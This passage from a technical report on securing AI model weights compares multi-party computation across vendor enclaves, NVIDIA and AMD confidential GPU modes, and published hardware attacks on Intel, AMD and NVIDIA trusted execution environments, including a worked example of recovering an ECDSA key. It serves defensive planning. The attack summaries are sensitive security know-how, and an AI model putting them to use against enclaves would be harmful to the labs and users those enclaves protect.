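The enclaves can add two secret-shared numbers without exchanging messages. Each enclave adds the pieces it holds, which gives 15, 15 and 10 as the pieces of the sum. These total 40, which is 8 modulo 16, the correct result for 5 + 3.

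Multiplication takes one round of messages. Multiplying out (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)(x₀ + x₁ + x₂) gives nine terms, and each enclave can compute three of them from its own pieces. The Intel enclave computes 9·6 + 4·6 + 9·11 = 177, which is 1 modulo 16. AMD gets 12 and Nitro gets 2, and the three results add up to 15, which is 5 × 3.

Each enclave now has only one piece of the answer and needs a second. Before sending its piece to a neighbour, it adds a random mask, because the unmasked piece could reveal something about its inputs. The enclaves generate masks that add up to zero, so the total doesn't change. Intel ends up with 4 and 2, AMD with 2 and 9, and Nitro with 9 and 4. The three pieces, 4, 2 and 9, still total 15.

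Language models mostly compute dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results. An enclave can add up its local results and send only the total, so a dot product of 4,096 pairs needs no more traffic than one multiplication. One of LLaMA-7B's matrices has 4,096 by 11,008 weights, about 45 million. To apply it to one token, each enclave sends only 11,008 numbers, or 88 kilobytes. *Panther* (2025) uses a different protocol that also takes one round per matrix product, with traffic proportional to the size of the output.

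Multiplying two scaled numbers doubles the number of fractional digits, so the enclaves have to cut off the extra digits without seeing the result. This step, called truncation, adds work after every matrix product.

Sharing also takes more memory. Each enclave stores two 8-byte pieces for each weight, while an ordinary copy of a model often uses 2 bytes per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, each enclave would need 16 terabytes instead of 2.

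### Why softmax and activation functions are expensive

Between matrix products, a model applies functions that are not simple sums and products. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, which set how much attention each earlier token gets. Activation functions such as GELU turn strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leave large positive ones nearly unchanged.

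These functions need comparisons, exponentials or division. Comparing two shared numbers is hard because no enclave can tell a number's size from the pieces it holds, so the enclaves need several rounds of communication to compare them. Dong and colleagues compute softmax as follows.

1. The enclaves find the largest score through a series of comparisons and subtract it from every score, so that no score is above zero.
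2. They approximate eˣ by (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings in a row. For x = −1 this gives 0.362, while the exact value is 0.368.
3. They add up the results, calculate the reciprocal of the total and multiply each result by it.
4. They replace the results for scores below −14 with zero, because those values are too small to matter.

Most of these steps depend on the one before, so the enclaves can't run them all at once. Dong and colleagues replace the GELU curve with four simpler pieces. No enclave may know which piece applies to a given number, so the enclaves calculate the result for every piece and multiply the wrong results by hidden zeros to cancel them.

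According to figures quoted in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026), softmax took 67.8% of the running time and GELU 18.6% when BERT-base, a small 12-layer language model, processed 512 tokens. *CipherPrune* (2025) explains that the work softmax requires grows with the square of the number of tokens, while GELU's grows in direct proportion.

Newer protocols have narrowed the gap. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduced the share of time spent on these functions and on truncation from 56% to 42% when running BERT-base with 128 tokens. A lab could also replace softmax with something simpler, but Dong and colleagues point out that the lab would then have to retrain the model, possibly with worse results.

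### How distance becomes delay

In each round, the machines exchange messages and wait for them to arrive. Each token therefore takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the network's round-trip time, however fast the chips are.

Ma and colleagues publish a latency formula and projected times for their two-party protocol. Together these imply about 1,116 communication rounds for the 12 layers of BERT-base, or about 93 per layer. Their figures for the 24-layer BERT-large imply about twice as many rounds, so the rate per layer is about the same. The table applies that rate to deeper models and counts only the time spent waiting for messages between the two parties.

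| Layers | Rounds per token | Machines 0.5 ms apart | Machines 30 ms apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,116 | 0.6 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 32, as in LLaMA-7B | about 3,000 | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 80 | about 7,400 | 3.7 seconds | 3.7 minutes |

At these rates, the 32-layer model would take about 12 minutes to generate a 500-token answer if the machines were 0.5 milliseconds apart, and about 12 hours if they were 30 milliseconds apart. The machines can process many users' requests in the same rounds, which raises total output but doesn't shorten anyone's wait.

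Keeping the delay short undermines the purpose of splitting the model. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.5 milliseconds to travel 50 kilometres and back. To keep the delay within that limit, a lab would have to put all the enclaves in one building or one area, where the same staff or the same government could reach them.

Some protocols need far fewer rounds because they do the matrix products with homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine calculate on encrypted numbers. *EncFormer* (2026) lists 7, 18 and 30 rounds of MPC per layer for three such designs. With 7 rounds per layer and machines 30 milliseconds apart, a 32-layer model would have about 7 seconds of network delay per token. But such designs usually protect a client's prompt from a server that already knows the weights, and the encryption takes a lot of computation.

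Another approach is to run the secret-shared model less often. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) proposes reducing the number of secure steps by having a public model suggest several tokens, which the private model then checks together. Results from Ma and colleagues support the idea, as running LLaMA-7B on 64 tokens at once took only 1.6 times as long as on 16.

### Measured speeds

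*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) made MPC much faster by moving the work to GPUs and preparing random data in advance. A test with a longer input in *Comet* (2025) shows how slow MPC can still be without such preparation. The table compares these results with the first LLaMA-7B run and the latest figures.

| Work | Model | Set-up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (2023) | LLaMA-7B | Three servers using CPUs, 0.1 ms round trip | 200 seconds for one token after an 8-token input |
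| Gupta and colleagues (2024) | Llama2-7B | Two parties with GPUs | 23 seconds for one run |
| Gupta and colleagues (2024) | Llama2-13B | Two parties with GPUs | 38 seconds for one run |
| *Comet* (2025), existing MPC methods | Llama2-7B | 5 gigabits per second | Over 60 minutes for 16 tokens after a 512-token input |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | LLaMA-7B | Two parties, one GPU each | 5.6 seconds for a 16-token input, 8.9 for 64 |
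| Ma and colleagues (2026) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Two parties, one GPU each | 6.2 seconds for a 16-token input, 10.6 for 64 |

The drop from 200 seconds to about 6 overstates the progress for a lab that wants to hide its weights. Dong and colleagues secret-shared the weights, but Gupta and colleagues ran the protocol between a client and the company that provides the model, so one party already had the weights. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. Their method also works with secret-shared weights, but *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that matrix products then take more resources.

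The latest times also leave out most of the network delay. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-base but project 3.4 seconds on a local network with a 0.5-millisecond round trip and 9.9 seconds on a slower one with a 4-millisecond round trip.

The two-party systems get their speed partly from a dealer, a third party that prepares single-use random keys before each run. Ma and colleagues needed 69 gigabytes of keys to run LLaMA-7B on 16 tokens and 160 gigabytes to run LLaMA-3.1-8B on 64. A lab could place the dealer in a third vendor's enclave. The dealer handles only random numbers, but these include the masks that hide the values the two parties exchange. An attacker who broke the dealer and either party could therefore recover the secrets, so the threshold would again be 1 of 3.

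Sending data between clouds could also be expensive. In tests by Dong and colleagues, producing a second token added about 2 gigabytes of traffic and 164 seconds. At an illustrative price of 5 cents per gigabyte, the traffic alone for a 500-token answer would cost about $50.

Protocols that reveal more can run faster. *PermLLM* (2024) describes a system that runs a model with 6 billion weights over a wide-area network, generating each token in about 3 seconds with about 20 megabits of traffic. The system computes the difficult functions on the actual values in shuffled order, which protects them less than keeping them secret-shared throughout.

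### What enclaves add to MPC

The protocols of Dong, Gupta, Ma and their colleagues assume that a dishonest party is semi-honest, meaning it follows the rules but tries to learn from what it sees. A party that breaks the rules can do more damage. In the multiplication example, Nitro could send 8 instead of 9 to AMD as its masked piece of the answer. The pieces 4, 2 and 8 would add up to 14 instead of 15, and the other enclaves would not detect the error. In some protocols, false messages can also make the honest parties leak secrets.

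Actively secure protocols catch such cheating, but their extra checks take time. Enclaves offer a faster way to enforce the rules. If every party proves through attestation that it runs the agreed program, and the hardware stops anyone from changing that program, a semi-honest protocol may be enough. Xu and colleagues describe earlier systems that combine enclaves and MPC in this way.

This shortcut fails when an attacker breaks an enclave. With replicated sharing among three enclaves, the consequences depend on what the attacker can do:

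- An attacker who can only read one enclave's memory gets two of the three pieces of every weight, which reveal nothing about the model.
- An attacker who also controls what that enclave sends can corrupt the answers, and the protocol no longer guarantees that the weights stay secret.
- An attacker who reads two enclaves gets the whole model.

Xu and colleagues therefore kept an actively secure protocol in Teedao, which tolerates up to t enclaves that leak their shares and send false messages.

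Across six standard tasks, including AES encryption, route finding and simple machine learning, MPC in Teedao's enclaves usually took less than 10% longer than the same kind of actively secure MPC outside Teedao. The largest overhead was 18%, for logistic regression. These figures don't include the slowdown from MPC itself. If MPC took 100 times as long as an ordinary program that works on readable data, an 18% overhead would make it 118 times.

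The tests used four or seven Intel TDX machines with round trips of at most 0.07 milliseconds. They did not include a language model or enclaves from different vendors.

Neither enclaves nor MPC protects the weights from people who can use the model. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop attacks based on a model's answers. A user could, for example, collect enough answers to train an imitation, so the lab would still have to control access and limit queries.

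### Choosing between key release and shared inference

Key release needs only one set of serving machines, and the custodians can be small machines. Replicated sharing needs three sets running at once. Each does at least twice the multiplication of an ordinary copy of the model, so the total is at least six times as much. Each set also needs fast chips from a different vendor, and few vendors make GPUs with enclaves.

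The lab could use CPU enclaves instead, but the model would run much more slowly, even without MPC. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion weights ran about 14 times slower in a TDX enclave than on a GPU. Most of the slowdown came from the CPU rather than the enclave, since the model ran 13 times slower on a CPU without an enclave.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls enclaves "the only pragmatic solution for protecting LLM inference". The measurements support that judgement for a chatbot built on a large model. Inference on secret-shared weights could still suit a small model that handles a few valuable requests overnight, if keeping its weights secret matters more than speed.

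| | Key release | Plain partition | Shared inference, threshold 1 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed if an attacker reads one serving enclave | The whole model | That enclave's layers | Nothing about the weights |
| Exposed if an attacker reads two | The whole model | Both enclaves' layers | The whole model |
| Added latency | About 1 second at startup, then about 1% in one test | A few network crossings per token | For 32 layers, at least 1.5 seconds per token at 0.5 ms and 1.5 minutes at 30 ms |
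| Memory for weights | One copy per serving machine | One copy, divided among the enclaves | About eight times a 16-bit copy in each enclave |
| Hardware | One vendor's confidential GPUs, plus small custodians | Fast enclaves from several vendors | Fast enclaves from three vendors, all running at once over a very fast network |

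## How few vendors make confidential AI accelerators

A lab that wants to run a large model inside enclaves, whether it releases a key to them or splits the weights among them by secret sharing, needs accelerators that support enclaves. As of October 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs are the only ones that an outside lab can clearly rent, load with its own weights and verify. AMD has announced a competitor, and Google and Apple run confidential AI services for their own products.

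Since an NVIDIA GPU also depends on an enclave on the server's CPU, a flaw in either chip can expose the weights.

### How NVIDIA's confidential mode works

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the mode needs a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, examined how it works on an H100:

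1. The server's operator turns the mode on, and it takes effect when the GPU resets.
2. As the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. It then blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region that can cover about 90% of its memory.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
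4. A verifier inside the virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.
5. If the report's 64 measurement records match NVIDIA's reference values, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.
6. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them inside its protected region.

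Both sides number their messages and use the number in the encryption, so an attacker can't replay an old message.

The weights are then unencrypted in GPU memory, where only access controls protect them. NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the connection between the processor and its memory. An interposer like those fitted under a server's memory modules would not work, because the GPU's memory is inside the package.

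Outsiders can't easily check the design. Gu and colleagues had to piece it together from patents, presentations and the one component with public source code. Their sources conflicted on which processor on the GPU produces the attestation report.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. On Hopper, one confidential virtual machine can use eight GPUs, but their NVLink traffic is unencrypted. When NVIDIA announced this mode, it explained that leaving out the encryption improves performance. However, anyone able to tap those links could read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts NVLink and supports up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

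Eight Blackwell B200 GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each would need 2 terabytes, so a lab would have to compress it or spread it over two servers. Spreading it is awkward because confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends.

NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single security domain, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. NVIDIA also designs the CPU, Vera, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Vera has built-in confidential computing. A lab using this system would no longer depend on Intel or AMD for its serving machines, but it would depend on NVIDIA for both the CPUs and the GPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA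 Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that production has begun.

### The cost of confidential mode

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without confidential mode on one server with eight B200s. They found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPUs calculated almost as fast in confidential mode and that the slowdown came from communication.

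In confidential mode, each command a CPU sends to a GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands for each round of new tokens, and confidential mode lengthened the round from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a group.

Another serving program, SGLang, normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next ones. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of this slowdown by moving the copying to a separate thread. They couldn't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink, which reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 10% to 18%.

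| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight model, unmodified SGLang | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| 72-billion-weight model, modified SGLang, 256-token answers | 1 | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-weight model, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model and answer length | 8 | About 3% |
| The same model, 256-token answers | 8 | 14% |
| Training a model, with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |

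Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds more overhead per token when answers are short, because most of that traffic occurs while the model reads the prompt and a short answer spreads the overhead over fewer tokens.

NVIDIA's own tests produced broadly similar results. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but in its tests of a 397-billion-weight model, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of users and prompt length.

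Earlier researchers also traced much of the overhead on Hopper to communication. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites one study that identified transfers between CPU and GPU as an important cause, and another that found switching between models took longer in confidential mode.

Encryption also slows down loading weights. With confidential mode on, Asad and Grunseid measured a CPU-to-GPU transfer rate of 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test, compared with 51.6 with it off, and about 10 in another test. Even at 3.5 gigabytes per second each, eight GPUs working in parallel could load a terabyte in about 36 seconds, less than the 80 seconds needed to download it over a 100-gigabit connection.

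### What an outside lab can use

| Accelerator | Can a lab rent it as an enclave? | Can it load its own weights? | Can it verify the enclave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Yes, at least for Hopper | Yes | Yes, with evidence from NVIDIA and the CPU vendor |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Unclear, as production has only recently begun | Yes, by design | NVIDIA promises hardware attestation |
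| AMD Instinct MI455X | Unclear | Probably, by design | Unclear |
| Google TPUs in Private AI Compute | No | No | Not as a customer with its own model |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | No | No | Not as a customer with its own model |
| AWS Trainium | Not through Nitro Enclaves | Only outside a Nitro Enclave | Not with Nitro Enclave evidence |

Google Cloud rents out NVIDIA H100s with Intel TDX. Alibaba Cloud (2026) documents a similar service and links to a guide for running a language model on it. NVIDIA's reference configuration, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, requires the hash of the lab's software image to be on record before a key service releases the production key.

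According to AMD's white paper on its CDNA 5 architecture, the MI455X supports an enclave and can encrypt traffic between GPUs. Up to 72 MI455Xs can work together in AMD's Helios rack. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) covers the chip's launch, but it's unclear whether any cloud yet offers the chip's confidential features to customers. For the earlier MI355X, AMD's brochure lists secure boot, proof of the GPU's identity and isolation between tenants, but those features alone don't protect a customer's weights from the server's owner.

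**Google.** Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for Google's own AI features, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Its CPU work runs in AMD enclaves. For work on TPUs, Google's AI chips, Google's technical brief describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", which is a weaker claim than calling it an enclave. As one safeguard, nobody can open a command shell on the TPU platform, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the TPU platform for Google, but not the AMD one.

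Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too complex for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that Apple is working with Google and NVIDIA to run new workloads on Google Cloud, so part of the service may now depend on NVIDIA too.

**AWS Trainium.** Customers can rent AWS's Trainium chips, but a Nitro Enclave's only connection is a local channel to its parent server, so the weights would have to leave the enclave to reach the accelerator. AWS could provide separate evidence about the whole server, but the lab would still have to trust AWS for both the chip and the evidence.

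NVIDIA's requirements for Hopper and Blackwell list only Intel and AMD host processors. The Rubin generation adds NVIDIA's own Arm-based Vera CPU, which gives the market another processor design but not another company.

### Connecting accelerators directly to enclaves

Bounce buffers cost time because the CPU has to encrypt data in software and copy it through shared memory. Newer standards let the GPU reach the virtual machine's private memory directly. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPU Confidential Computing Secures AI Workloads* describes three parts:

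- SPDM authenticates the device and sets up secure communication.
- TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, manages the device's connection to the virtual machine.
- IDE encrypts the data on PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices.

The CPU needs matching support, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO. According to AMD's white paper on SEV-TIO, the virtual machine first checks the device's identity and configuration. If it accepts the device, the two can exchange data directly in private memory.

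Every component between the CPU and GPU, including any PCIe switch, must support TDISP. Blackwell's hardware does, and AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* lists it for EPYC 9005 processors, depending on the platform and device. But Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for the system they tested. Once available, TDISP should speed up transfers to the GPU and could restore direct network access, but it won't remove the overhead of encrypting NVLink traffic.

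TDISP could also make it easier for more companies to build confidential accelerators, because a new chip could use the same standard to connect to Intel and AMD enclaves. However, the virtual machine would have to trust each device more. With a bounce buffer, a compromised GPU can read only the memory that the virtual machine shares, but with direct access it could also read any private memory the virtual machine opens to it.

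### Two vendors in series

Using an Intel CPU with an NVIDIA GPU doesn't split the secret between the two vendors. The confidential virtual machine handles the data key and the weights before they reach the GPU, so an attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory doesn't need to break the GPU. The weights can also be read on the GPU by an attacker who gets past its access controls, without breaking the CPU.

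Attestation also depends on both chips, because the software that checks the GPU runs inside the CPU's enclave. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to run GPU workloads unprotected while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

Engineers describe parts as being in series when the failure of any one of them is enough to break the system. If each of k parts has an independent chance p of failing, the chance that a system in series fails is

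1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a key that needs every share, the chance of failure is pᵏ, as in the estimate for Myst's chips. With two vendors and the 5% yearly risk assumed earlier, the system in series has a 9.75% chance of failing in a given year, compared with 0.25% for the split system.

The next table uses the same 5% for each CPU and GPU product, assuming that the attacker can reach the serving machines and that flaws in different products are independent.

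| Serving machines | Products that can each expose the weights | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Intel CPUs with NVIDIA GPUs | 2 | 9.8% |
| Some Intel and some AMD CPUs, all with NVIDIA GPUs | 3 | 14.3% |
| One Intel and NVIDIA fleet and one all-AMD fleet, each with all the weights | 4 | 18.5% |
| The same two fleets, each with one share of every weight | None | 1% |

The last row is by far the safest but requires MPC, which is too slow for most large models. It also requires AMD GPUs that the lab can rent and verify as enclaves.

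A Vera Rubin rack still has two kinds of chip that can fail, so its risk from flaws would be similar to that of the first row. But a government would have to force NVIDIA to cooperate to obtain the weights, whereas with separate vendors in series it can force either company.

### Which kinds of diversity are practical

Using custodians from different vendors remains the most useful form of diversity. Custodians don't need GPUs, so a lab can choose among Intel, AMD and Nitro enclaves today.

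A lab could also use hosts with different CPUs, since Lenovo's deployment guide lists tested NVIDIA configurations on both Intel and AMD servers. Running both at once would expose the weights to flaws in either vendor's CPUs, but the lab could keep its AMD servers in reserve and have the custodians refuse to send them the key. If someone disclosed a serious Intel flaw, the lab could change the policy, shut down its Intel servers and continue on AMD. This would improve availability without adding a way to steal the weights before the switch, as long as nobody could change the policy alone.

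This plan doesn't help if NVIDIA's GPUs have a flaw, since both groups of servers use them. A second fleet with AMD GPUs could eventually provide a backup, and the lab could keep it locked in the same way. If the lab needed to run both fleets, it could put different models on each, so that a flaw in one vendor's GPUs would expose only the models running on them.

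## Attacks that break several vendors' enclaves at once

The calculations with a 5% yearly risk assumed that flaws in different vendors' enclaves are independent. Published attacks are one way to check that assumption. Some work on more than one vendor's enclaves because the vendors encrypt memory in similar ways, their processors work on similar principles, or the enclaves run the same software. Others exploit a mistake that only one company made.

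Most attacks that broke both Intel and AMD enclaves require physical access to the server. Most software-only attacks affect only one vendor. Adding a second chip vendor therefore helps more against a remote hacker than against someone inside the data centre.

### Memory encryption with the same weakness

Early SGX processors encrypted each write to memory differently, even if the data was the same, and could detect data that someone had altered or replaced with an older copy. Intel dropped this design when it moved SGX to servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AMD and Arm also chose lighter encryption for their enclaves. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) compares what each design guarantees.

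| Enclave | Hides data | Detects altered data | Detects old data (freshness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

All three companies faced the same demand for large, fast enclaves, so a buyer who switches vendors usually gets the same weakness. Even the "yes" for altered data in TDX requires the operator to turn on cryptographic integrity. By default, TDX uses a weaker check called logical integrity.

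The newer designs are also deterministic, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose an enclave repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address, and an attacker watching the memory sees 3C, 3C, A7, 3C. The attacker can't decrypt any of these values but can tell that the third answer was different. If the attacker knows that the first answer was "no", they can work out the rest.

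BadRAM alters a small chip on a memory module so that the module reports more memory than it has. Two addresses then lead to the same memory cell, and a malicious host can use the second to get around the processor's access controls. The researchers broke SEV-SNP attestation this way with about $10 of equipment. Intel's server enclaves already checked for duplicate addresses at startup, and AMD later added a similar check.

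Battering RAM (2025) gets past startup checks with an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts and creates duplicate addresses afterwards. Keysight (2025) puts the cost at under $50 and reports that the attack let researchers read and change SGX memory and falsify SEV-SNP attestation. The attack works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

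WireTap, also published in 2025, is a passive attack. Researchers recorded encrypted traffic on DDR4 memory, built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to data, and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted the key within 45 minutes.

### How TEE.fail takes a key

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues extended this approach to the newer DDR5 memory with TEE.fail, an attack that affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

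It targets a common signature scheme, ECDSA. To sign a message, a program chooses a random number k and computes

s = (h + r·x) / k

where h is a hash of the message, x is the private key and r is a public number derived from k. The program must keep k secret, because anyone who knows it can calculate the private key as x = (s·k − h) / r. For example, if x = 7, k = 3, h = 5 and r = 4, then s = 33 / 3 = 11. Someone who learns k can compute (11·3 − 5) / 4 = 7. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.)

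The signing program processes k a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed point for each group of bits. An attacker who can recognise the encrypted form of each point can tell which ones the program used and reconstruct k. Constant-time code, designed to take the same time whatever the secret, doesn't prevent this because the attacker observes the data rather than the timing. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone connected to the memory wires from doing so.

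The consequences were different for Intel, AMD and NVIDIA:

- On Intel machines with a fully up-to-date status, the researchers extracted the key that certifies SGX and TDX attestation keys. They could then forge statements for either product.
- On an AMD Zen 5 machine, they extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside the confidential virtual machine, not AMD's attestation key.
- For NVIDIA, they did not break the GPU. They presented genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer and used the broken Intel attestation to make the rest of the system appear trustworthy.

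The difference between Intel and AMD comes partly from where each keeps its attestation keys. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel's SGX and TDX hold theirs in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

### How DDRop brings back old data

In DDRop, published in September 2026, an interposer makes a memory module discard a write without alerting the processor. The old data stays in place, still decrypts correctly, and looks current. De Meulemeester and colleagues list $159 of parts for each interposer, excluding development and assembly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to interfere with DDR5 memory instead of only reading from it.

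On TDX, the researchers targeted page tables, which determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears each new page table before use. The researchers dropped those writes, so their own entries stayed in the table and gave them access to any physical address.

In one attack, they used this access to switch another virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original settings. This worked only with TDX's default integrity mode.

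The second also works with the stronger mode. An attacker starts a malicious virtual machine, replaces its recorded measurement with that of approved software and requests an attestation statement. The false statement has a genuine signature, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key.

DDRop also affects server SGX and SEV-SNP. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* says that the attack's effect on SEV-SNP is more limited and that a simple software patch is not feasible.

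### Side channels that processors share

Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work can leave traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can sometimes infer secrets by measuring those traces. Intel, AMD and Arm all use speculative execution because it makes processors much faster.

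An attack technique may not work on every vendor's enclaves, because the designs differ in detail. The Hacker News (2025) covered two recent examples. VMScape affects both AMD and Intel processors, but it crosses the boundary between a virtual machine and its host and does not break SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. L1TF Reloaded builds on an Intel flaw and can expose data from other virtual machines on the same server. Amazon said that it did not affect customers' data on its Nitro system.

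Hosts can also learn about an enclave from ordinary features of the processor. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) studied what a host can observe when software in a TDX virtual machine requests memory pages and competes for cache space. These observations reveal which parts of memory a program uses, and this can expose a secret if the program's behaviour depends on it.

AMD responded with a bulletin, *TDXRay* (2026), which lists server processors from the EPYC 7003 to the EPYC 9005 series as affected but states that the research introduces no new vulnerabilities in AMD products. AMD advises developers to use constant-time algorithms and, where appropriate, to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. A custodian that performs a few cryptographic operations can follow this advice more easily than a server running a large AI model.

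The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from changes in ciphertext. The attack relied on deterministic encryption, which TEE.fail later exploited too.

### The same software in different enclaves

Using chips from different vendors doesn't protect against a bug in a program that every enclave runs. A bug in the code that reads incoming requests, for example, could let a hacker take over the Intel, AMD and Nitro enclaves with the same message. The hacker wouldn't need a hardware flaw or access to a data centre. Each enclave could still produce a valid attestation statement, because it started with the code its owner approved.

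Operating systems can create the same problem. Confidential virtual machines commonly run Linux, and Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) points out that Nitro enclaves do too. It advises treating a breach of any component inside a Nitro enclave as a breach of the whole enclave. In the 2024 Heckler attack, a malicious host sent unexpected interrupts to a virtual machine, and Linux inside it handled them in a way that changed how programs ran. The attack worked on both TDX and SEV-SNP. Linux developers responded by changing how the kernel handles those interrupts.

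Similarly, the attested TLS flaw affected Cocos AI on both Intel and AMD because the same faulty software ran on both.

Intel and AMD both treat the motherboard's startup firmware, known as UEFI, as untrusted, so a flaw in it should not expose an enclave. But an attacker who controls the firmware can control the host, and many attacks on enclaves start with control of the host. If Intel and AMD servers used the same vulnerable firmware component, an attacker could gain that control on both.

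A lab can reduce these risks by using different operating systems or cryptographic libraries as well as different chips. SGX already provides some variety because it doesn't need a full guest operating system. The lab still has to write or adapt its own application for each platform, and a bug in any code it reuses may affect every platform that runs it.

### Flaws confined to one vendor

ÆPIC, disclosed in 2022, affected only Intel processors. Certain reads from the processor's interrupt controller returned leftover data, which could include secrets from SGX enclaves. An attacker needed administrator access to the server. Intel issued updates for its processors and SGX software.

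StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A malicious host can change an undocumented control setting to shift the stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its temporary data. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), researchers recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature. The attacker must run code on the same processor core as the virtual machine, so disabling hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core, is a temporary defence. AMD released fixes for its main server processors in July and October 2025, before the public disclosure in January 2026.

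The Fabricked attack exploits AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of a processor. SEV-SNP relies on a table that records who may access each page of memory, and AMD's security processor fills in this table during startup. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's writes, leaving the table incomplete even though SEV-SNP reported that it had started correctly. The host could then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

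Like DDRop, Fabricked stops important writes from reaching memory, but it requires no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5, and AMD also listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* described another software-only attack through the same internal network. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, which again lets the attacker access protected memory and forge reports.

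The lack of an equivalent Intel attack is weak evidence that Intel is safer. Schlüter and colleagues initially considered both vendors but found it infeasible to analyse Intel's checks, which are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more of its startup code, which gave them a starting point for their analysis. Some flaws may look specific to AMD because researchers can examine its design more easily.

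### The attacks compared

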